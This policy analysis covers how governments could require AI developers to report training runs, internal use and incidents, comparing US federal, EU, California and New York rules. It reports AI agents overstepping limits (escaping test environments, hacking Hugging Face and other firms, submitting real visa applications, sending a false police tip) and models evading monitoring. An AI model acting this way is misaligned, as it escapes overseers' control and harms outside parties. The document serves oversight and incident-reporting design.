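The most detailed federal design so far came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing large models, and on 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have covered anyone in the United States who was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, building or coming to possess a very large computing cluster, or who planned to do either within six months. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies met these conditions at the time. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

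The rule defined a cluster as machines connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that maximum takes 100,000 chips that each peak at about 10^15 operations per second. Such a cluster would need eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of its peak. The rule also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without that instruction, a company could have counted them as one and halved its total.

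Suppose a company planned to start a covered run on 1 September. It would first report the run in its 15 April notice, which would cover the period to 15 October, and again in its 15 July notice. Notices would also be due on 15 October and 15 January. After a notice, the bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one, with extensions on request. In later quarters, the company would have to confirm if it had nothing to report, and it could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

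The questions had to cover the subjects in the 2023 executive order, and could cover any other activity or risk that raised national security concerns. Separating a short notice from later questions is worth copying because it let officials ask about a new danger without amending the rule, but companies could not know in advance what they would have to answer.

The timetable left a gap. A company that decided on a run on 16 April and started it the same day would not have to report it until 15 July, when a 90-day run would be finishing. Its answers to the bureau's questions would come at least some days later. But companies rarely start runs of this size on a day's notice, and a planned run would appear in an earlier report.

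The bureau promised to keep all the information confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defence. The bureau called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. However, companies were to send their first notices to an ordinary departmental email address.

President Trump revoked the underlying order before the bureau issued a final rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*. A general freeze on new regulations then paused the proposal. *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for the purpose. The January 2024 survey was probably the only round of answers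 the government collected under the order.

The legal power used also affected the content. Because the Defense Production Act concerns the supply of goods for national defence, the bureau had to justify safety questions by arguing that the armed forces might one day buy products containing these models. A statute written for AI safety would not need that argument, and a new president could not repeal it alone.

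### What the EU and California collect

The EU requires one notification for each model that reaches the systemic-risk threshold, whereas the Commerce Department wanted one every quarter. Providers have two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the threshold or when they learn that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notification establishes only that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category, so officials need another source for anything more.

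The fuller record is the technical documentation. Annex XI of the act lists its contents for authorities and Annex XII its contents for downstream businesses, according to the part of the Code of Practice reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The authorities' list includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute and energy use. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a standard Model Documentation Form helps companies compile this information. The AI Office receives the documentation on request, so a company's file can be complete without any official having read it.

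Developers of systemic-risk models who have signed the Code also send the AI Office a model report that describes the model, the company's risk analysis, the safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information, according to Kodama and Chen. The public gets little beyond the summary of training content, for which the AI Office supplies a template, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes.

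California makes much more information public. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

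SB 53 requires smaller developers to disclose much less in their release reports than large developers must. Every frontier developer has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. This is mostly product information rather than safety information. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

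California does not require developers to disclose training plans or details of clusters. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required companies to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of shutting the model down before they began training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the 2025 law replaced these requirements with duties at deployment. State officials may therefore first learn of a new model when the public does, unless a summary of internal use has mentioned it.

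The Commerce design is better for a government that wants time to prepare, and California's is better for one that wants outsiders to check companies' claims. A legislature could adopt both without much duplication, since a company would write the two reports at different times and about different things.

### A short registry or a wider exchange

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of frontier models. It starts from the fact that governments already register many less novel products. EU chemicals law, for example, makes companies register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Company registration has an even simpler purpose, to identify someone a court or regulator can hold responsible. A model registry would let officials see which models exist, enforce rules against the right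 ones and write later rules for particular kinds of model. It would also help civil servants build technical knowledge.

The registry would be deliberately small. Developers would register a model before public deployment and mostly supply information they already had: its size, compute, training data, general architecture, hardware, security standards, functions, test results and plans for monitoring. They would also identify themselves and say whether the model was open-source. They would check each entry twice a year and, for a family of similar models, maintain entries only for the most capable. The registry would set no safety standard and issue no licence, but businesses would have to confirm that any frontier model they used was registered, which would give developers a strong commercial reason to register.

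McKernon and colleagues' comparison with other industries is persuasive for basic facts such as who made a model and who is responsible for it. It is weaker for test results, because a chemical's properties stay the same, while a developer may change a model several times between registry updates. The proposal's timing is also a weakness, because a company that never deployed its best model publicly would not have to register it.

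The second proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), covers more of the model's life and sorts information by who can act on it. Only governments would learn about current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, the data and the reward functions, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts, who would advise the government on what to request. This information would include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents.

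The reasoning is that competitors can use a warning to fix the same weakness in their own models, whereas details of a training run would mainly help them compete. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. It would matter less under a mandatory rule, where covered companies have to contribute anyway, though it might encourage foreign developers or those below the threshold to contribute.

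Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard, but it also makes a better product, so a company could plausibly call it commercial and withhold it from the exchange. They also say the government bodies involved would need good information security, technical skill, the authority to respond, and independence. They suggest sending some reports straight to specialised agencies, such as cybersecurity or biosecurity agencies. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would presumably benefit from an exchange that protected its training methods. The distinction is sensible, but this affiliation is a reason to examine where they draw the line.

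A new reporting office would do better to start with something like the registry, which a small staff could run and whose entries would be fairly easy to compare. Reward functions and full training recipes are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an office without specialists could do little with them. But even a short form should cover upcoming training runs and near misses, because officials can use that information without deep technical knowledge.

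### Publishing reports or filing them confidentially

Publishing a report gives it readers whom the government doesn't have to pay. Academics can compare a company's tests with their own, customers can choose between suppliers, and employees can notice when a public statement doesn't match what they see at work. But a company has good reason to make a report bland if its competitors and critics will read it. In a confidential filing, it can describe a failed safeguard in detail, though whether it does will depend on what the government may later do with the information. Only the government office that receives the filing can check its quality, and that office may have few people able to judge it.

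An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internally used models. The final version moved them into confidential summaries, a change that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the concessions to opponents. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may see them. The concession is defensible, because an honest account of how an unreleased model evades its monitors could help an attacker. But the public could at least have been told that a company had made an assessment, when it did so, and whether the model had crossed one of the thresholds in the company's own framework.

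SB 53 also lets companies redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand. A drafter could strengthen this by requiring companies to file the unredacted version with the office when they publish the redacted one, although keeping more secrets in one place would make the office's own security more important.

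The trade-secret exception needs limits because almost any unpublished fact about a model has some commercial value. A statute can list what a company may never redact. The best candidates are the risks the company tested for, whether outsiders took part in the testing, and how the results compared with the company's own thresholds. These facts reveal little about how to build a competing model. For compute, a company could publish a range, such as "above 10^25", and file the exact figure confidentially. It could publish training dates when it releases the model, since they no longer reveal much by then.

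Without a duty to publish, outsiders may learn very little, as the current federal arrangement shows. In August 2026 the White House had no plans to release the framework for its voluntary review of new frontier models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The review reportedly exempts American open-weight models. This exemption is strange on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model after release but cannot recall weights already downloaded.

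### When the duty to report should begin

A reporting rule that takes effect at release misses models that a company uses only internally. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. It also reports that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, the government would receive release reports only on the weaker models, not on the ones that most worry the companies' own employees.

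The article does not name Mills's more than two dozen sources, so outsiders cannot check the details. But there is also public evidence that strong unreleased models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which fairly summarizes the case for reporting on internal use.

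SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Its release report is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for evaluating or developing the model. For internal use, large developers must send the state only summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that has made no assessment arguably has nothing to send, though it would then have to explain how this fits with its published framework. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries.

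The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Kodama and Chen point out. A company could argue that this exception covers a model it uses only to write code and run experiments. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to the whole life of a model, but a signatory's duty to evaluate does not help if the law does not cover the model. Legislators elsewhere can avoid this argument by stating that their rules cover internal use.

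The start of training is the earliest practical time for a report. Developers have little to report then, because nobody has tested the model, the plan may change and the run may fail. That justifies keeping the first report short, but not omitting it.

A fuller report should follow before staff begin using the model widely. By then the company can test the model, and the main dangers of internal use have yet to arise: the model may gain access to company systems, help build its successor or interfere with its own monitoring. The rule needs to define "widely". SB 53 requires developers to describe how they review risks before they use a model "extensively internally", but doesn't define the phrase. A rule could count use as wide when people outside the team that built the model get access, or when the model can change code or run experiments without a person approving each step. The second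 test would cover a model that only ten people use to direct thousands of automated agents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). These disclosures would give a government some warning if AI systems were taking over the research that produces their successors. Companies would have trouble reducing their use of AI to one reliable figure, so it may be better to begin by asking which tasks the models perform and who checks the work.

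### A specimen form

The form below is for an imaginary model, Heron 2, from an imaginary developer, Larkfield AI. The company would fill it in over three stages: at the start of training, before wide internal use and on release.

| Field | Due | Entry | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | Start of training | Larkfield AI; the head of safety is the contact | Public |
| 2. Model | Start of training | Heron 2, for text and code; successor to Heron 1 | Confidential until release |
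| 3. Training dates | Start of training; corrected at the end | 4 January to 20 March 2027 | Confidential until release |
| 4. Training compute | Start of training; corrected at the end | 4.8 × 10^25 operations, including 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning | "Above 10^25" public on release; exact figure confidential |
| 5. Size and data | Before internal use | 1.2 trillion parameters, 150 billion of them active; 40 trillion tokens of existing text and 10 trillion generated tokens | Summary of data sources public on release; the rest confidential |
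| 6. Cluster | Start of training | 20,000 chips at one site, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second | Confidential |
| 7. Weights | Before internal use | Two copies, both held by Larkfield; 35 staff have access; defences designed to stop criminal groups and insiders | Type of attacker public on release; the rest confidential |
| 8. Danger tests | Before internal use; updated on release | Below Larkfield's threshold for biological weapons, above its first threshold for hacking; outside testers had 20 business days and an unguarded version | Results against thresholds public on release; tasks and methods confidential |
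| 9. Internal use | Before it begins; then every three months | 400 staff; writes code and runs experiments; two blocked attempts to get round access limits | Date of latest assessment public; the rest confidential |
| 10. Release | On release | 2 June 2027, through Larkfield's own service; extra monitoring of requests about hacking | Public |

Heron 2 is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, and neither the model nor its cluster would have met the conditions in the Commerce Department's proposal. An official can check the fourth field against the third and sixth. Over 75 days, 20,000 chips at the stated speed would perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the 4.8 × 10^25 Larkfield has declared. Breakdowns and restarts could easily account for the difference.

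## Writing the duty to report incidents

Every three months, Larkfield would list blocked attempts to get round its access limits. Officials would need to hear about a successful attempt much sooner, so a reporting rule needs a separate duty to report incidents. The drafter has to settle what counts as an incident, when the time limit starts and how long it runs, whom the developer must tell, what evidence it must keep and what happens after the report. The definition needs the most care. When OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in 2026, California officials concluded that the state's reporting duty did not apply.

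### What counts as an incident

A law can define an incident by the harm it causes or by the control that failed. Harm is the usual starting point. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, defines a hazard as a flaw in the system. When that flaw interacts with the outside world, it can lead to an event, which the paper calls a harm event if it causes harm and a near miss if it could have but did not.

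Three of the four categories of critical safety incident that California and New York share require harm: theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. Few cyberattacks would reach that level. The fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, requires no harm.

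The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident mostly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice has a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Code is easier to apply to an AI agent that hacks a company without injuring anyone.

In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition based on control. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are models with tools that let them pursue a goal on their own. Johnson (2026) points out in *Federal agencies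 recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the title reflects the US government's new preference for the term "super intelligence", or SI.

Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

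An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so the command is not the primary cause of a control incident. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system. One event can be both, but an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission.

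A case that Anthropic disclosed in October fits the definition well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt and nobody had hacked the model, so a definition based on harm would not cover the event.

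The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody, Wei and Heim would call that a near miss, but the agencies would call it an incident. A statute that uses the term without defining it could cover either successful escapes or only blocked ones. The agencies' definition is more useful for AI, because a successful escape should be reported promptly even if the agent does no damage.

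Drafters should copy the definition of a control incident from the guidance itself, because the NSA (2026) used a narrower one in its press release. The press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a laboratory would meet the guidance's definition but arguably not the press release's.

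Even the formal wording is too vague for a law with fines. The agencies do not define "significant", and they leave a scale of severity for future work. A company could also dispute which implicit policies it had. A statute could instead list the events that always count as incidents: an agent gains access to a system outside its permitted environment, disables or evades monitoring, or, without authority, copies model weights, moves sensitive data, spends money or contacts an outside party. A general clause could cover whatever the list leaves out, perhaps with no penalty for a company that misjudged in good faith whether the clause applied.

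### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | Event | Time limit | Clock starts when the developer | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
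| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
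| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learns of the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach may still be spreading when the developer finds it, so officials can limit the damage if they hear early. It can also take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

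California's 24-hour duty requires the developer to tell whichever authority suits the nature of the incident, according to the statute as reproduced by the legal site CounselStack. That authority may not be the Office of Emergency Services, the only body that receives all the other reports. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so it is not quite clear whether the developer must then file a second report with the office. Adding a sentence that requires a copy to the office would close this gap.

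The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as the number of days allowed. US securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, counted from when they decide it is material to investors, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A company that takes three weeks to decide still has all four days to report. SB 53 starts the clock at discovery, which is better, but a developer could still say it had discovered an odd event and not yet a "critical safety incident". A drafter can close that gap by starting the clock when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has happened.

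Suppose a developer confirms an incident at 6 pm on a Friday. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall at 6 pm on Monday. If the company also decided on Friday that the incident was material to investors, its securities disclosure would be due on Thursday. California's 15-day deadline would fall on a Saturday. The developer would have little more than a weekend to learn what had happened before New York's deadline, so its first report should be short.

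### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, as Merken and Scarcella report. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

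Two parts of the California statute could have produced that result. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models. If the agents ran on a model below the compute threshold, the law encouraged OpenAI to report the incident but did not require it. Sam McCandlish's complaint that the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside the rules supports this explanation.

The list of critical safety incidents would probably have excluded the breach anyway. No public account of it mentions a death or an injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. There is also no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the only remaining category is deception of the developer. An agent can bypass a control without deceiving anyone, for example by exploiting a badly configured network. OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed materially greater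 catastrophic risk, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

OpenAI would not have been exempt just because the agents were in a test. The deception category excludes only tests designed to provoke that kind of deception, and a test of hacking skill has a different purpose. California's reporting form has a field for whether an incident involved internal use. The legislature evidently expected some reports about unreleased models, but it set the required harm so high that few events during testing will qualify.

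OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The result was most likely different because the EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's and because the Code's five-day category covers a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is injured. OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to notify, since the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only for research before release. OpenAI may have decided that telling the authorities was safer than relying on that exception.

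New York's act was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because the act uses the same compute threshold and four categories as California's. At the federal level, Merken and Scarcella found no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Other federal and state laws would have applied only in specific circumstances, such as if the breach had exposed certain personal data or a listed company had judged it material to investors. The breach was plainly a control incident under the October guidance, and also a cybersecurity incident targeting Hugging Face, but the guidance is voluntary.

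The case has changed some positions in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the breach. The California Legislature had written in its findings that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation might then be needed. The breach was not a catastrophe, but it came to light within about ten months of the governor signing the law.

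A legislature could fix both problems with short amendments. It could require a covered developer to report incidents involving any of its models, whatever their training compute. It could also add a category for an agent that enters an outside party's computer system without permission, even if it causes no injury or financial loss. Drafters elsewhere would benefit from testing their own definitions against the Hugging Face breach before they publish a bill.

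### Three clocks in the Philadelphia case

A less serious case shows how much time can pass before any deadline starts. According to Hoefer, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Hoefer times detection and notification separately in such a case. Suppose that the model sent the tip on 15 July, and that Anthropic found it on 25 September and reported it to the police on 5 October. The exact dates are invented. Detection would have taken 72 days and notification another ten. Anthropic's report would have been a week late under a 72-hour rule and five days early under a 15-day rule. Neither rule would have penalised Anthropic for the 72 days before it found the tip.

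Most of the delay was therefore in detection, which a shorter reporting deadline would not have sped up. Starting the clock at the event would not work either. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 30 July, eight weeks before Anthropic knew of the tip. A company cannot report an event it does not know about, and fining it for missing the deadline would also give it a reason to dispute when the event happened.

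A better approach is to regulate detection directly. The law could require a developer to review the outside actions of its agents within a fixed time, such as seven days. It could also treat the developer as having discovered an incident once a reasonably careful company would have found it. To apply that second test, regulators would need some idea of normal practice, which they could get by collecting the dates of occurrence, detection and notice in every report. Of these, SB 53 requires only the date of the incident. Officials therefore cannot tell from the report whether the company met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery.

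The case also raises the question of who should be told. The Philadelphia police needed to know that the tip was false, and a confidential report to a state emergency office would not have helped them. SB 53's reporting section does not require developers to notify the people or organisations that an incident affects. The federal guidance treats notifying them as a separate practice from notifying the government or informing the public. A website owner may well notice an agent's strange behaviour before the developer does, and the guidance also recommends that companies set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

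### Evidence, investigation and follow-up

Kara argues that existing rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents, independent experts to investigate them or the industry to learn from them. As evidence, the GovAI brief notes that the public heard of the recent cases only from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, government evaluators and independent researchers. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because California keeps incident reports confidential, so developers could have filed some without outsiders knowing. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little if the Hugging Face breach was below the reporting threshold.

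GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
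7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

GovAI's recommendation to cover training and testing is broader than some earlier proposals. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report incidents after deployment, and compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous research in the life sciences. GovAI's scope now looks clearly better, because a rule limited to incidents after deployment would have missed several of the events of 2026, which happened while companies were testing their models.

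Attribution means connecting an action on someone else's computer to the agent that took it. The victim may see only a series of requests from a rented server. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers allege involved OpenAI-linked agents. A safety record should establish whether such allegations are true. A rule could require developers to record the model, test and account behind each outside connection, so they could answer a victim's query within hours. An agent that steals someone else's credentials might still be hard to trace.

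The data worth preserving includes the agent's instructions, its outputs, the commands it ran, its network traffic and the exact version of the model. California's incident section doesn't require companies to keep any of this. Under the federal guidance, as Hoefer describes it, companies should preserve evidence in tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause.

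A rule needs a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs, perhaps six months for agents with internet access, and a ban on deletion once somebody suspects an incident. A duty to preserve evidence only from the moment of detection would not protect logs that had already been deleted. In the Philadelphia example, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the tip about six weeks before anyone looked for it. Storage costs are a fair objection, because agents produce a huge volume of records. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because of this volume. A rule could reduce the cost by requiring full records only for actions that reach outside the test environment, but investigators would then know less about how an escape began.

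The existing laws require fairly little after a report arrives. California's office must review each developer's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. The developer may, but need not, file an amended report if it learns more. The section does not require an outside investigation or a repair. GovAI says the EU also does not require independent external investigations or routine sharing of lessons among developers. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach were voluntary. GovAI judges that they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

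Before these incidents, in March 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, along with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and a channel for the public. A new agency would take time to staff, and only a handful of people outside the laboratories have the skills. A small government could start with the power to appoint an investigator for a single incident and give that person access to the company's logs and staff.

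### Near misses and the aviation comparison

Investigators can study many near misses to learn which safeguards fail often, whereas a single accident shows only which ones failed that time. If ten developers each report that an agent found the same kind of stolen password during a test, an official can warn the rest of the industry before an agent uses one. Near misses also show which safeguards work, because in each case something stopped the event from becoming an incident.

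Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential programme in which pilots, controllers and others report unsafe events that did not end in an accident. NASA removes the reporters' names before it shares the information, and it has no power to punish them. Wei and Heim write that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, separately runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come from one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and some of the duplicates add details missing from the first report.

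This comparison supports a system for reporting near misses, but aviation's programmes are largely voluntary, whereas GovAI wants to add near misses to the mandatory rules. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims need opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more readily to a body that can't fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

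AI also differs from aviation in who notices a near miss. A pilot knows when two aircraft came too close, but the evidence of an AI agent's close calls is often in logs that only its developer holds. A voluntary system would depend on a few companies, some of which might report nothing. A duty to report near misses is therefore probably justified. These reports would go to a technical body that cannot impose fines, while serious incidents would go to the regulator. Employees should be able to report to either body, since they may know of events that the company has chosen not to classify as near misses.

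The industry already shares some information of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary exchanges, in which a developer might brief an agency about a new capability or early results from red-team tests. A duty to report near misses would make part of that exchange mandatory. Companies might then speak less freely in informal meetings, which is a real drawback, but the government would also hear from companies that had never attended one.

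### Objections

The most practical objection is that officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. Johnson writes that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. If developers filed 2,000 separate reports and an official spent four hours on each, the work would take 8,000 hours, or a year's work for about five people. A new state office might not have five people who could understand the reports.

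This argument supports sorting reports by severity, but it doesn't justify leaving out near misses. If thousands of escapes happened and companies missed most of them, the government has more reason to ask about them. A single configuration mistake can cause hundreds of escapes, and one report with a count would cover them all. If the 2,000 events came from 50 causes, the same official could review them in 200 hours. A rule could require companies to give notice within 72 hours when an agent enters an outside system or harm is still possible, to report within 15 days any control incident that stayed inside the company, and to submit a quarterly table of near misses grouped by cause.

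Developers also object that short deadlines force them to report before they know what happened. In the first three days a company may not know which model was responsible, how far it got or whether it is still active, and its engineers may be busy containing the event. A wrong early report can mislead other companies, and correcting it takes time. The usual remedy is to split the report in two. A first notice would give only the time of detection, the systems affected, the steps taken and a contact person, and would mark anything uncertain. A full account of the causes would follow within, say, 30 days, with a duty to correct earlier mistakes. California's compromise, a single report within 15 days, is rather late for an emergency and leaves too little time for a proper investigation.

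Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these facts would be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. A company that fears this will probably let its lawyers write the report, and engineers elsewhere will learn little from it.

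California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which stops a journalist from obtaining a report from the state but does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. A safe harbour could offer more protection, though it might also shield a company that had been careless. Drafters can reduce the problem somewhat by limiting the first notice to times, systems and actions, which would come out in a lawsuit anyway through the logs, and leaving questions of fault to the investigation.

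## Compelling, checking and protecting the reports

Under a voluntary scheme, a company that fears a candid report might be used against it in court can decline to report. A mandatory rule removes that option, but officials must then check whether the reports are true, and companies will want to know who else can use them. Whether a mandatory rule is worth the trouble depends partly on how well developers have reported voluntarily.

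### The record of voluntary disclosure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The promise carried no penalty for companies that broke it, and by spring 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with a published framework, so about eight signatories still had none.

Companies also released some models without a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a short technical and safety summary. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. SB 53 now requires a report no later than the release, so a delay like Google's or xAI's would break the law if the model were above the compute threshold.

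Both sides can cite the agent breakouts of 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of them clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI still released a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR investigate it, and Anthropic published a long account of its own cases. These documents go well beyond the "short and plain statement" that California's incident form requires.

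OpenAI and Google were both slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

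In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face case (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Relying on press reports, they wrote that OpenAI learned of its agent's escape only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

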